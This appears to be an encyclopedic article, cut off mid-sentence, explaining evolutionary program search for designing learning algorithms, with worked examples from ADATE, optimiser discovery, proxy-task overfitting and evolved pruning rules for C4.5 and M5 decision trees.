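# Automated design of learning algorithms by evolutionary program search

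## What it means to search for better learning code

Machine learning is the study of programs that improve with experience. Automated algorithm design is the attempt to have a computer write some of those programs. An evolutionary search system makes many altered copies of a piece of learning code, runs each copy on a training problem, scores the result and keeps the better copies to alter further. ADATE (Automatic Design of Algorithms Through Evolution), which Roland Olsson began in the 1990s, was an early system of this kind. Later systems have applied the same method to neural-network optimisers and recurrent neurons. It has also been applied to whole training scripts, with language models writing the changes.

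The ambition to have computers program themselves is about as old as the field of machine learning. Pappa, Ochoa and colleagues (2013), in *Contrasting meta-learning and hyper-heuristic research*, trace it to Arthur Samuel's work in the 1950s, when "machine learning" meant exactly that. It proved too hard, and researchers settled for the narrower meaning of learning from experience. Evolutionary program search returns to the original ambition by having computers write programs that learn from experience.

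### The parts of a training program

Take a small neural network that reads a 10×10-pixel image of a digit and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. It has 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. Every input connects to every hidden unit and every hidden unit to every output, which makes 2,200 connection weights. Each hidden and output unit also has an offset, its bias, for another 30 numbers. The program that trains the network fits on a few lines:

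```
w = initialise()                  # starting weights and biases
for step in range(5000):
    x, y = next_batch()           # some images and their correct labels
    p = network(w, x)             # predictions (activation functions inside)
    L = loss(p, y) + penalty(w)   # error plus regularisation
    g = gradient(L, w)            # slope of L for every weight
    a = schedule(step)            # learning rate for this step
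    w = w - update(g, a)          # update rule
```

*Initialisation* sets the 2,230 numbers before any learning happens. If all the weights started equal, the hidden units would always receive identical corrections and the network would behave as if it had only one, so programmers draw the weights at random. *Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* (Dang, 2014), a master's thesis that applied ADATE to neural networks, describes one standard method, which draws each weight uniformly from the range $-1/\sqrt{n}$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the previous layer. For the hidden units here, that range is −0.1 to 0.1.

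Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, sums the results, adds its bias and passes the total through an *activation function*. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number into the range −1 to 1, and the rectifier, $\max(0, x)$. The function has to be non-linear because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For digits it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer, which is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The *gradient* is a list of 2,230 slopes, one for each weight or bias, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight or bias increased. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

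The *update rule* uses the gradient $g$ to change the weights $w$. Plain gradient descent is $w \leftarrow w - \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Momentum adds a velocity, $v \leftarrow \mu v - \alpha g$, and sets $w \leftarrow w + v$, so the velocity builds up when even a weak gradient points the same way for many steps. AdamW, a standard choice for most deep networks, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. An update rule together with its stored averages is an optimiser. The *learning-rate schedule* changes $\alpha$ over time, usually reducing it. One simple schedule is $\alpha_k = a/(b+k)$ at step $k$, with constants $a$ and $b$.

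*Regularisation* makes the network less likely to memorise chance details of its training examples. The most common form adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2$ to the loss, which keeps weights small unless larger ones improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Dropout instead switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training.

Many of these formulas are heuristics that researchers kept because they worked in experiments. Nobody derived $a/(b+k)$ as the best possible schedule, for example. A search could therefore plausibly find better formulas.

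### Training, tuning and program search

Training changes the 2,230 weights and biases but not the code. Hyperparameter tuning changes the few numbers the programmer typed in, such as $\alpha$, $\mu$, $\lambda$ and the number of hidden units. A tuner usually has no gradient to follow, so it runs the whole training program once per setting and compares the outcomes. Program search changes the code itself. It might replace the division inside AdamW with an operation that no choice of constants could reproduce. Since constants are also part of the code, a program search normally does some tuning too, which makes its results easy to misread.

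AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, is designed to keep these activities apart. It fixes the task (data, model, loss and target score), and entrants supply only the training algorithm. In its self-tuning track, one set of hyperparameters must serve nine different tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of how the activities get confused. The entry that placed second out of 13 was nominally AdEMAMix, an optimiser that blends a fast and a slow average of past gradients. Its settings phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, so gradually that the entry was effectively a well-tuned version of an older algorithm, AdamW, throughout.

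To show that a search has found better code, researchers need to compare the result with a tuned version of the old code. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, using a search for new optimisers that started from AdamW. They repeated the search with only the constants free to change and four times the computing power, but the full search still scored clearly better on the small tasks used in the search. This shows that changing the code found improvements that tuning did not, but leaves open how much of the gain would carry over to large models.

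Pappa and colleagues describe the same division as three levels of generality. The lowest is a trained classifier, which labels images. The next is the algorithm that produces classifiers, and the highest is a system that produces such algorithms. In 2013 they knew of only two systems at the highest level. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. A search that discovers a better way to train digit recognisers meets that definition only if the discovery also makes the search system better at searching.

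### The evolutionary loop

The user first picks a target function, the part of the program that the search may rewrite while everything else stays fixed. In the program above it could be `update`. Each version of it is a candidate. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Start with a population of candidates, often copies of the best code that humans have written.
2. Choose a parent and apply a variation operator, the procedure that makes a new candidate from an old one.
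3. Run the new candidate inside the full program and let an evaluation function return a score.
4. Decide which candidates stay in the population, and go back to step 2.

Chen and colleagues used a simple version of evolutionary search. They started with a population of 1,000 programs, all copies of AdamW. In each cycle, the search picked two programs at random, copied the better one, and randomly inserted a statement, deleted one, or changed one argument of a statement. The new program then replaced the oldest one in the population. ADATE differs mainly in using systematic code transformations and favouring short programs.

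Selection matters because good programs are extremely rare. Chen and colleagues estimate the number of possible programs of length $l$ as $n_f^{\,l}\, n_v^{\,n_a l}$, where $n_f$ is the number of available functions, $n_v$ the number of variables and $n_a$ the average number of arguments per statement. Their version of AdamW has nine statements and nine variables, with two arguments per statement on average, and their language has 45 functions. That gives $(45 \times 9^2)^9$, or about $10^{32}$ programs of the same length, not counting different choices of constants. When they sampled more than two million programs at random, the best was much worse than AdamW.

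Genetic programming, which became popular in the early 1990s, is the best-known family of methods built on this loop. It evolves programs, often represented as trees whose branches are operations and whose leaves are variables or constants. Mutation replaces a random part of a program, and crossover swaps parts between two parents. Pappa and colleagues attribute its success in algorithm design to the expressive power of the representation and doubt that the evolutionary operators explain much of it. They cite mixed evidence. Genetic programming beat simple hill-climbing in one comparison on classification algorithms, but local search did better on a different set of problems. They also note that most of what genetic programming had produced by 2013 was closer to a formula than to an algorithm, with no loops or nested conditions.

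*OPTScientist* (2026), a paper on automated optimiser discovery, describes a trade-off in how much freedom to give the search. Unrestricted code search yields many invalid or brittle programs, while a narrow search space is easy to check but tends to return close variants of known methods. Chen and colleagues give an example of the second problem. Earlier searches fixed how momentum was tracked, so they could not have found Lion, the optimiser discovered in the 2023 search, which tracks momentum differently. The 2023 search allowed more freedom but produced many invalid programs, and early trials made no progress until a filter removed these programs before execution.

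### How many candidates a budget buys

Evaluation dominates the cost, because scoring a candidate means training something with it. If one evaluation takes $s$ seconds, one processor completes $T/s$ evaluations in $T$ seconds, and $P$ processors working independently complete $P$ times as many:

$$N = \frac{P \times T}{s}$$

Three days is 259,200 seconds. With 1,000 processors, the formula gives:

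| Time per candidate | Candidates in three days |
|---|---|
| 0.1 second | about 2.6 billion |
| 10 seconds | about 26 million |
| 1 hour | 72,000 |

The formula is consistent with figures from a real search. Chen and colleagues used 100 chips for about 72 hours, with evaluations of up to 20 minutes. For those values the formula predicts at least 21,600 candidates, and they report 20,000 to 30,000. The search generated roughly ten times that many programs, but most were equivalent to a program it had already scored, so it reused the cached result.

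$s$ can be large. Scoring each candidate on nine tasks with five random starts per task multiplies it by 45. The first AlgoPerf competition, which Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, is an extreme example. Scoring one self-tuning entry took about 1,847 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, a thousand such machines running for three days could score 39 candidates.

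In response to concerns about computing time, Pappa and colleagues argue that even a slow search probably takes a small fraction of the time a human needs to design a new algorithm. That may be true, but it does not help a search that can make only 39 attempts in a space of $10^{32}$ candidates.

Searches usually evaluate candidates on a proxy task, a small, quick training problem that stands in for the larger target task. Dang used a set of synthetic 10×10-pixel digits because ADATE evaluates millions of programs and each run should finish in under about ten seconds, while training a deep network could take weeks. Chen and colleagues used smaller models, less data and fewer training steps, and some of their target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies. Many systems also use staged evaluation, in which only candidates that pass a short test get a longer one.

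### Why the search needs held-out data of its own

A candidate may score best on the proxy by luck or by exploiting one of the proxy's peculiarities. Within a single dataset, the routine remedy is to hold out some examples. A typical split uses 60 per cent of the examples to fit the weights, 20 per cent (the validation set) to choose hyperparameters and 20 per cent (the test set) for one final measurement. Program search never fits weights to the validation examples, but it selects code by its score on them, and with enough candidates this selection fits the code to those examples.

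Suppose a million candidates all have a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent, and each is scored on its own random sample of 1,000 images. The standard error of one score is about 0.95 percentage points, and the highest score will be about 94 per cent, so the search will appear to have found a four-point gain where there is none. In practice, all candidates are usually scored on the same images, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of candidates. This is why overfitting by tuning may become visible only after many evaluations, as *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) points out.

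The best measurements come from hyperparameter tuning. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed large published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test scores. They define overtuning as the gap in test error between the setting a run finally selects and the best setting it selected earlier. Among runs that had found some real improvement, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning. About 10 per cent ended with a setting that did worse on test data than the default or the first one tried. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in others it affected more than half of the runs. Schneider and colleagues also discuss a 2019 study of Kaggle machine-learning competitions by Roelofs and colleagues, which found little overfitting even though entrants repeatedly scored themselves on the same public data.

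Program search can change far more than tuning, which adjusts only a few numbers, so it should be at least as prone to overfitting the proxy task. Chen and colleagues observed this overfitting when they tested programs from their searches on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point in a search, the score on the larger task began to fall while the proxy score kept rising. This happened 15 per cent of the way through one search and 90 per cent of the way through another. Across 50 searches, the fall began early in about half, and searches where it began late tended to yield better optimisers.

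The search therefore needs two levels of held-out data, examples within each dataset and whole tasks that the search never uses. Pappa and Freitas used both in a system for evolving rule-learning algorithms. For every candidate, the system trained a classifier on part of each dataset in a "meta-training set", measured accuracy on the rest of that dataset, and scored the candidate by its average accuracy across the datasets. They then tested the finished algorithm on different datasets from other fields.

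It is easy to omit the final test set when searching for learning code. In an experiment from *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), coding agents write programs that train optimisers on synthetic functions, and each program is scored on a separate task, Ant. Because the search selects programs by their Ant scores, Ant is validation data. A fair measure of how well the winning program generalises needs tasks not used for training or selection.

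Testing a learning algorithm on held-out tasks reveals failures that testing on held-out examples misses. The first AlgoPerf competition paired some of its tasks with altered versions, such as one with a different activation function, and cancelled an entry's score on a task if it trained the altered version too slowly. The change to the molecular-property task was minor, but five of the eleven algorithms in the main track lost their score this way after reaching the target on the original. All five were designed by people, and one was the organisers' own baseline.

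How much the held-out tasks should differ from the search tasks depends on what the user wants. Pappa and colleagues argue that an algorithm specialised for one family of problems should beat a general one on that family. An organisation that evolves an algorithm on last year's data to use on next year's needs held-out problems of the same kind. Testing a claim to have found a better optimiser for neural networks in general requires held-out tasks with different architectures, different data and much larger models.

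## How ADATE builds and selects programs (1994–1999)

Olsson first built ADATE to write short recursive programs that work on lists and trees, such as one that sorts a list. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for J Roland Olsson* lists the founding publications: a thesis at the University of Oslo in 1994, an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1995, two conference papers in 1998 on writing specifications and managing the population, and one in 1999 on inventing functions. Olsson and his students later applied the same basic search to learning algorithms and, in 2002, to ADATE itself.

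### The language and the specification

ADATE writes programs in a small subset of Standard ML, a functional programming language. According to Aler Mur's university lectures, *Programación Automática*, the subset has little more than type definitions, function definitions, `let` (which defines something for local use) and `case` (which chooses between branches). It has no loops, so a function repeats work by calling itself. The subset is also purely functional, meaning that a variable never changes once it has a value and an expression's result depends only on its inputs. This makes automatic editing safer, because replacing one expression cannot cause hidden changes to data used elsewhere in the program.

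The user describes the problem in a specification. For sorting, it would contain:

- the data types, here lists of numbers and the truth values `true` and `false`
- the functions and symbols that ADATE may use, which for sorting were `false`, `true`, `<`, `nil` (the empty list) and `cons` (which puts an element at the front of a list, and which ML programmers usually write as `::`)
- a set of sample inputs
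- an evaluation function that scores what a candidate returns
- optionally, a program to start from.

Crossley, Kitzelmann and colleagues (2009) explain in *Evolutionary Programming Guided by Analytically Generated Seeds* that ADATE begins with a single empty function when it has no starting program. The search then rewrites only the body of that function.

The evaluation function does not have to compare outputs with known answers. In *Automatic Design of Algorithms through Evolution (ADATE)*, Olsson describes programs that steer a vehicle using its range sensors and gyros, and nobody had to supply the correct steering command for each moment. Learning code can be evaluated in the same way, since nobody has to know the ideal weight update in advance.

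Writing a good specification takes skill. Aler Mur recommends sample inputs that grow harder gradually and include special cases. According to its abstract in Langdon's bibliography, Olsson's 1998 paper on the subject argues for splitting complex problems, such as language understanding, into several stages and shows that ADATE can also write parts of a specification.

### A sorting program with an invented helper

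Dang gives an example of a sorting program that ADATE evolved. With more readable variable names, it is:

```
fun f xs =
  case xs of
    nil => xs
  | x :: rest =>
      let
        fun g ys =
          case ys of
            nil => x :: nil
          | y :: more =>
              case x < y of
                true  => x :: ys
              | false => y :: g more
      in
        g (f rest)
      end
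```

(Dang's listing has the equivalent of `x :: more` in the `true` branch, which would lose the element `y`. The correct expression is `x :: ys`.)

An empty list is already sorted, so `f` returns it unchanged. Otherwise `f` sets aside the first element, `x`, sorts the rest by calling itself, and passes the sorted rest to the helper `g`, which inserts `x` in order. If `x` is smaller than `y`, the first element of the sorted rest, `g` puts `x` in front. If not, `y` stays in front and `g` repeats the comparison with the next element.

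Given the list [3, 1, 2], `f` sets aside 3, then 1, then 2, and reaches the empty list. As the recursive calls return, `g` inserts 2 into the empty list, giving [2]. It then inserts 1 before 2, because 1 is smaller, giving [1, 2]. Finally, it inserts 3 at the end, because 3 is larger than both, giving [1, 2, 3].

This method is insertion sort. The specification contained no insertion function, so ADATE had to invent `g`. Since `g` is defined inside `f`, it can use `x` directly and needs only one argument.

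### The atomic transformations

ADATE changes programs with a few basic edits, which Olsson calls atomic transformations. Dang and Aler Mur between them describe five:

- *Replacement (R)* swaps part of the program for a newly written expression. It can produce almost anything, which also makes it expensive, since the number of possible expressions explodes with their length.
- *Replacement preserving equality (REQ)* is a replacement that does not lower the program's score. ADATE has to run the changed program to find out whether a replacement qualifies.
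- *Abstraction (ABSTR)* moves a piece of code into a new function and puts a call to that function in its place.
- *Case distribution (CASE-DIST)* moves a function call inside the branches of a `case`. For example, `h (case b of true => u | false => v)` becomes `case b of true => h u | false => h v`. The result is the same, but a later edit can now change one call to `h` and leave the other alone.
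- *Embedding (EMB)* changes the number or type of a function's arguments to make the function more general. It could give `g` an extra argument to serve as a counter, for instance.

ADATE creates helper functions through abstraction. Olsson (1999), in *How to Invent Functions*, describes abstraction as the reverse of inlining, in which a compiler replaces a function call with the function's body to save time. He also compares it to gene duplication, where a copied gene can take on a new role. The comparison fits in one respect, because code that was used in one place can now be called from anywhere in the program, including from within itself.

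### Compound transformations and neutral steps

A single atomic transformation rarely improves a program, so ADATE chains several into a compound transformation and adds the final result to its list of possible survivors. The table is a hand reconstruction of how such transformations could turn a function that returns its input unchanged into the sorting program. A real run could take another route. The eight test lists are the two possible orders of two different numbers and the six possible orders of three.

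| Step | Type | Change | Symbols in program | Lists sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | `f xs` returns `xs` | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | REQ | `f` takes the list apart and rebuilds it with `x :: f rest` | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | ABSTR | the code that adds `x` becomes a helper, `g ys = x :: ys` | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | REQ | `g` checks whether `ys` is empty, but returns `x :: ys` either way | 15 | 2 |
| 4 | REQ | if `ys` is not empty, `g` checks whether `x < y`, but still returns `x :: ys` either way | 22 | 2 |
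| 5 | R | if `x < y` is false, `g` returns `y :: x :: more` | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | R | `g more` replaces `x :: more` | 23 | 8 |

Step 5 lets `x` move one place to the right. This is enough to sort any two numbers, and any three unless the largest comes first. Step 6 lets `x` move as far as necessary.

The first four steps make the program 22 times as long, but it sorts no more lists than before. These steps are neutral, and the programs they connect form a plateau, a region of the search space where every program has the same score. A search that accepted only improvements would be stuck at step 0 unless it happened to write nearly all of step 5 at once. REQ and ABSTR let ADATE move along the plateau until one more replacement improves the score.

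Crossing a plateau is only useful if a program on the other side scores higher, which depends on the test inputs. If all the test lists had ten elements, the step 5 program would probably score zero on a small test set, like the function that does nothing. It sorts a random list of length $n$ with probability $2^{n-1}/n!$, which is two in three for $n=3$ but only about one in 7,000 for $n=10$. Including easy inputs, as Aler Mur advises, gives partial solutions a chance to score.

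Neutral edits are easy to make, but most do not lead to better programs, so ADATE uses heuristics to limit the combinations it tries. After ABSTR, a later R or REQ must use the new function. A recursive call must have a shrinking argument and a case in which the recursion stops, and the test inputs must activate more than one branch of a new `case`. Such rules remove many programs that would run forever or contain dead code.

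Some useful changes still need two edits that bring no benefit separately. Dang noticed that when ADATE predicts a continuous number, its programs almost never branch. His explanation is that a branch needs both a comparison that yields true or false and a `case` that uses the result, and neither is much use alone. ADATE therefore tends to find one formula for all inputs. Dang thinks this may be why its solutions to such problems generalise better than its classifiers, which often divide the inputs into many small regions.

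The number of combinations also rises quickly with program size. In a program with 24 symbols, there are $24^3$, or about 14,000, ways to choose the locations of three successive edits. With 240 symbols there are about 14 million, not counting the choice of what to write at each location. In *Improving the Scalability of Automatic Programming*, Berg and Olsson (2005) addressed this problem with a new way to merge several transformations into one, based on covering arrays. These are small sets of test cases that include every combination of values for any few settings. Berg and Olsson found the method a useful addition in 18 experiments.

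### Which programs survive

ADATE calls its population the kingdom. It adds a new program only if every program already there is larger or worse. It then removes all programs that are both larger and worse than the new one. The kingdom is therefore a Pareto front, in which each program scores better than all smaller ones.

In the sorting example, the program from step 0 is in the kingdom. The programs from steps 1 to 4 cannot enter it because they are larger and score no better, so they can exist only as intermediate stages within a compound transformation. Step 5 produces a larger program that sorts six lists, so it enters the kingdom. Step 6 produces a program that is smaller and scores better, so it replaces the one from step 5.

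The preference for small programs is meant to limit overfitting. A long program has room for special cases that happen to suit the test inputs, and under this rule every addition must improve the score. But a large program can still be selected for fitting noise, because any gain on the test inputs counts. Size is also an imperfect guide to how much a program can overfit. Dang points out that a short program can represent a very complicated model, such as a large decision tree whose branches share helper functions.

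At the end of a run, the user picks a program from the front. In the later paper *Automatic Synthesis of Neurons for Recurrent Neural Nets*, Olsson, Tran and Magnusson (2022) chose the one with the lowest error on validation data. They also regarded a big jump in size for a small gain in score as a sign of overfitting.

ADATE also takes running time into account, with several built-in evaluation functions that weigh speed and size differently. But the test inputs may be too easy to reveal a slow program. Crossley and colleagues asked ADATE for a function that swaps the first and last elements of a list, and gave it examples of up to four elements. The best program it found from an empty start is correct and short, but slow on long lists. For a list of four or more elements, it calls itself twice, both times on a list two elements shorter. It makes 5 calls for a list of four elements but 1,535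 for a list of 20, and the number roughly doubles with every two elements added. A person would write a version that goes through the list once or twice, but the running times hardly differ on four elements.

### The cost-limit loop

ADATE also has to decide how much effort to spend on each program in the kingdom. Every program $P$ has a number $C_P$, its cost limit, which starts at 1,000. In Dang's account, the loop is:

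1. Put the starting program in the kingdom.
2. Pick the program with the lowest cost limit.
3. Apply $C_P$ compound transformations to it, which gives $C_P$ new programs.
4. Try to insert each of them into the kingdom.
5. Double $C_P$ and go back to step 2.

Here are five rounds of the sorting example. A is the empty function, which sorts none of the eight lists, and B returns its input unchanged. C is the program from step 5 of the table above, and D is the finished program.

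| Round | Picked | Variants made | What happens | Cost limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1,000 | B enters | A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| 2 | B | 1,000 | nothing enters | A 2,000, B 2,000 |
| 3 | A | 2,000 | nothing enters | A 4,000, B 2,000 |
| 4 | B | 2,000 | C enters | A 4,000, B 4,000, C 1,000 |
| 5 | C | 1,000 | D enters, C leaves | A 4,000, B 4,000, D 1,000 |

Round 4 is very lucky, because getting from B to C takes five atomic transformations in a row. In practice, B's limit would probably have to double many more times first. After 20 doublings it would be about a billion. Getting from C to D is much easier, because it takes one replacement with a two-symbol expression. If eight symbols are possible in each position, there are 64 such expressions and 24 places to put them, which gives about 1,500 edits to try. ADATE could well find the right one during its first few visits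 to C.

The search always visits a new program quickly, because its limit is low. If the program yields no improvement, its limit soon reaches those of the older programs, and the search returns to them with a higher limit. After $k$ visits to a program, the search has generated $1{,}000 \times (2^k - 1)$ variants of it, more than half of them in the latest visit. Computer scientists call this kind of repeated search with a growing limit iterative deepening.

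ADATE uses the score to decide which programs to keep, but not to choose the parent. It chooses the kept program it has explored least, so in the example the useless program A is explored as much as B. This wastes effort, but it also prevents the search from concentrating entirely on the current best program when the path to a better one starts from a simpler program.

ADATE's loop has no stopping condition, so even after finding D, it would keep searching for a smaller or faster sorting program until the user ended the run.

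### Why large programs need small steps

Syntactic complexity, ADATE's measure of size, takes account of how common each symbol is. If the symbols in a program have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, its syntactic complexity in bits is

$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_i .$$

A symbol with probability 1/2 adds one bit and a symbol with probability 1/8 adds three. Now suppose that a computer writes programs blindly, drawing each symbol independently with these probabilities. The chance of producing one particular program is the product of the probabilities:

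$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n = 2^{-S}.$$

Producing that program takes $2^S$ draws on average. Since $2^{30}$ is about 1.07 billion, a billion draws are enough for an expression of about 30 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of draws needed, so a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only ten bits to the length of expression the search can find, or about three symbols if every symbol has a probability of 1/8.

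Many different programs do the same job, which shortens the search somewhat. If a thousand equally likely versions would be acceptable, the search needs a thousandth as many draws, equivalent to removing about ten bits. This helps little when the program is large. At three bits per symbol, the 23-symbol sorting program has 69 bits and would take about $6 \times 10^{20}$ draws. The AdamW program from which Chen and colleagues started their optimiser search would have about 106 bits if all its symbols were equally likely. The LSTM, a standard neuron for recurrent networks, has 324 bits in ADATE's language and would take about $3 \times 10^{97}$ draws.

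Small steps change the arithmetic. If a search can recognise each successful step before it starts on the next, the costs add up and no longer multiply. For steps that require new expressions of $b_1, b_2, \ldots, b_k$ bits, the number of draws is roughly

$$2^{b_1} + 2^{b_2} + \cdots + 2^{b_k} \quad \text{rather than} \quad 2^{\,b_1 + b_2 + \cdots + b_k}.$$

The largest expression on the route to the sorting program has ten symbols, or 30 bits. By this formula, all the replacements on the route together take about 1.1 billion draws. Having to pick the right place for each edit raises that figure, while ML's type rules lower it by, for example, allowing only a number after `<`. The estimate is still optimistic, because the search can't tell which neutral steps lead in the right direction and has to follow many that don't. But the total could be many times higher than $10^9$ and still be far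 below $10^{20}$.

Starting from existing code helps for the same reason, since the search has to find only the difference between the old program and a better one. Crossley and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 18 small problems with lists and numbers. They took correct solutions from IGOR2, a program that works out recursive functions by analysing examples, deleted parts of them and gave ADATE the remainder. The partial solutions made the search considerably faster on several problems. For addition and for inserting elements into a sorted list, however, ADATE did no better with them than without them.

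### The weakness with numerical constants

ADATE is much better at finding structure than at finding numerical constants. Dang shows this with the simple physics problem of predicting the speed at which a ball hits the ground when dropped from height $H$. The correct formula is $\sqrt{19.6H}$. The typical solution that Dang examined approximated this formula with 13 operations and did not contain the constant 19.6. One part of it multiplied $H$ by nested tanh and square-root functions that in effect served as a constant. Dang calculated that the product behaves much like $0.57H$ for positive heights.

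One would expect this from the bit count, since choosing a number to three significant digits takes about ten bits, as much as three ordinary symbols. Another reason, Dang suggests, is that the right value of a constant depends on the code around it. If a transformation changes that code, the old number is usually wrong, and the new program may score badly even if its structure is better. A function such as `g` in the sorting program is more likely to still work after such changes. Dang suspects this is partly why ADATE does so well on classical algorithms, which rarely contain arbitrary numbers.

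Learning algorithms contain many constants, from learning rates to the range of the starting weights. Olsson and colleagues say that ADATE gained simple mechanisms for optimising constants a few years after 1995. Dang still described constants as a weak point in 2014.

### Comparison with genetic programming

Genetic programming usually begins with a large population of random programs and relies heavily on crossover, which swaps code between them. Aler Mur calls crossover a bad way to transform programs and notes that genetic programming does not usually evolve recursion or loops. The sorting program suggests why crossover works badly. Its fragment `y :: g more` makes sense only where `y` and `more` are parts of the same list and `g` inserts something into it. In another program, `g` might do something else or not exist. In a recursive program, one misplaced symbol can also make the result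 wrong for nearly every input or keep the program running forever.

ADATE's edits are more careful. ABSTR and CASE-DIST preserve the program's behaviour, REQ checks that the score has not dropped, and the heuristics rule out many kinds of faulty recursion. ADATE also works systematically from small programs to larger ones. Aler Mur lists programs it has produced that sort lists, generate all permutations of a list, insert and delete items in binary trees, transpose matrices and find paths in graphs. These go well beyond the loop-free formulas that Pappa and colleagues say made up most of genetic programming's output in algorithm design.

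Such a list does not show which of ADATE's features account for its success. Aler Mur's account of PIPE, a 1997 system without crossover, provides some separate evidence about that feature. PIPE learns which symbols tend to be useful at each position in a program and draws new programs accordingly. On a standard logic problem (deciding whether the number of ones among six bits is even or odd), it succeeded in 70 per cent of runs, against 60 per cent for genetic programming, with fewer than half as many evaluations. On fitting formulas to data, it did better than genetic programming in 24 per cent of runs and worse in 33 per cent. The lack of crossover evidently did PIPE little harm, but PIPE has none of ADATE's transformations, so these results do not show how much the transformations contribute.

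Later versions of ADATE include a form of crossover that exchanges edits rather than pieces of code. ADATE takes a compound transformation from one program and applies it to another.

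## Rewriting the rules inside decision trees and heuristic solvers (2007–2016)

Olsson and his colleagues also used ADATE to replace heuristic formulas that people had written. In *Improving decision tree pruning through automatic programming* (2007), Stig Erland Hansen and Olsson applied it to the formula that C4.5, a popular learning program, uses to decide how much of a decision tree to keep.

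### How C4.5 prunes a tree

A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests to it. A tree that predicts whether a car is likely to be stolen might check the car's model and then whether the owner parks in the street. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the predicted class. C4.5, Ross Quinlan's successor to his program ID3, builds a tree by repeatedly adding the test that best separates the classes in the training cases.

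Near the bottom of the tree, each question applies to only a few cases, so the pattern it captures may be due to chance. Pruning removes such questions. Eibe Frank's thesis, *Pruning decision trees and lists*, describes the aim as eliminating the parts of a model that reflect chance alone. C4.5 works from the bottom up, and at each question it compares keeping the subtree to replacing it with a single leaf that predicts the most common class.

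Counting training errors can't settle the matter, because an extra question never increases them. C4.5 therefore uses a pessimistic estimate. If a leaf classifies $c$ of its $n$ training cases correctly, its observed error rate is $e = (n-c)/n$, and C4.5 estimates the true error rate as

$$\frac{e + \frac{z^2}{2n} + z\sqrt{\frac{e}{n} - \frac{e^2}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 0.69.$$

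This is the upper end of a confidence interval, and with $z = 0.69$ the true rate should exceed it about one time in four. It raises the error rate more for small leaves than for large ones. C4.5 averages the estimates for a subtree's leaves, weighted by their numbers of cases, and replaces the subtree with a single leaf if that leaf would have a lower estimate. The formula is a heuristic, because the interval requires a random sample and C4.5 has already fitted the tree to these same cases.

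### The evolved error estimate

Hansen and Olsson started ADATE from a simple implementation of this pruning method. The evaluation function ran each candidate inside the tree learner on several datasets and measured how well the resulting trees performed. Dang reproduces the part of the code that estimates the error, before and after evolution:

```
# original                              # evolved
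e = (n - c) / n                         v1 = tanh(tanh(tanh((n - c) / n)))
z = 0.69                                v2 = sqrt(tanh(tanh(sqrt(n))))
a = e/n - e*e/n + z*z/(4*n*n)           v3 = tanh(sqrt(sqrt(c)))
b = e + z*z/(2*n) + z*sqrt(a)           estimate = (v1 + v2) / v3
estimate = b / (1 + z*z/n)
```

For a leaf with 10 cases, 8 of them correct, the original function returns about 0.30 and the evolved one about 1.14. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the evolved function no longer estimates one. The table shows what happens in larger leaves with the same observed error rate:

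| Correct cases | Observed error | Original | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 1.141 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.200 | 0.229 | 1.071 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.209 | 1.065 |

In large leaves, `v3` is close to 1 and `v2` is close to 0.87, so the evolved function returns a slightly compressed error rate plus 0.87. The extra 0.87 does no harm because pruning only compares two numbers, and adding the same amount to every leaf's estimate raises both equally. Small leaves still get a penalty, mainly because `v3` is smaller when there are few correct cases.

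The two functions often lead to the same decision, but not always. Suppose 1,000 cases reach a question, 600 of class A and 400 of class B. One answer leads to a leaf with 351 As and 149 Bs, and the other to a leaf with 249 As and 251 Bs. Keeping the question gets 602 cases right, against 600 for a single leaf. The original formula gives 0.413 for the split and 0.411 for the single leaf, so C4.5 would prune the split. The evolved formula gives 1.213 and 1.220, so the same procedure would keep it, mainly because the nested tanh functions reduce high error rates more than low ones. This favours questions that separate easy cases from hard ones.

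Gradient descent could not have fitted this function, because it relies on the slope of the score with respect to the estimate, and that slope is zero almost everywhere. The score changes only in sudden jumps. In the example, lowering the original estimate for the split by 0.001 leaves the tree unchanged, while lowering it by 0.003 reverses the decision. Ordinary supervised learning would not work either, because it requires the right output for each $c$ and $n$, which nobody can supply, whereas ADATE needs only the score of the finished tree.

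Dang's account shows that ADATE found a very different rule that works. He reports that the evolved version was better but gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the gain is unclear. He also mentions no comparison with the original formula after retuning $z$, so a different constant might have done as well.

### Pruning and smoothing in M5 trees

Huynh's later master's thesis at the same college, *Improving M5 Model Tree by Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015), gives the figures missing from Dang's account. Huynh applied ADATE to M5, which predicts numbers using a linear formula in each leaf. He chose two rules for which he could find no proof in the published descriptions of M5.

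The pruning rule multiplies a model's training error by $(n+v)/(n-v)$, where $n$ is the number of cases and $v$ the number of parameters in the linear formula. The smoothing rule reduces sudden jumps between neighbouring leaves by blending each prediction with that of the node above:

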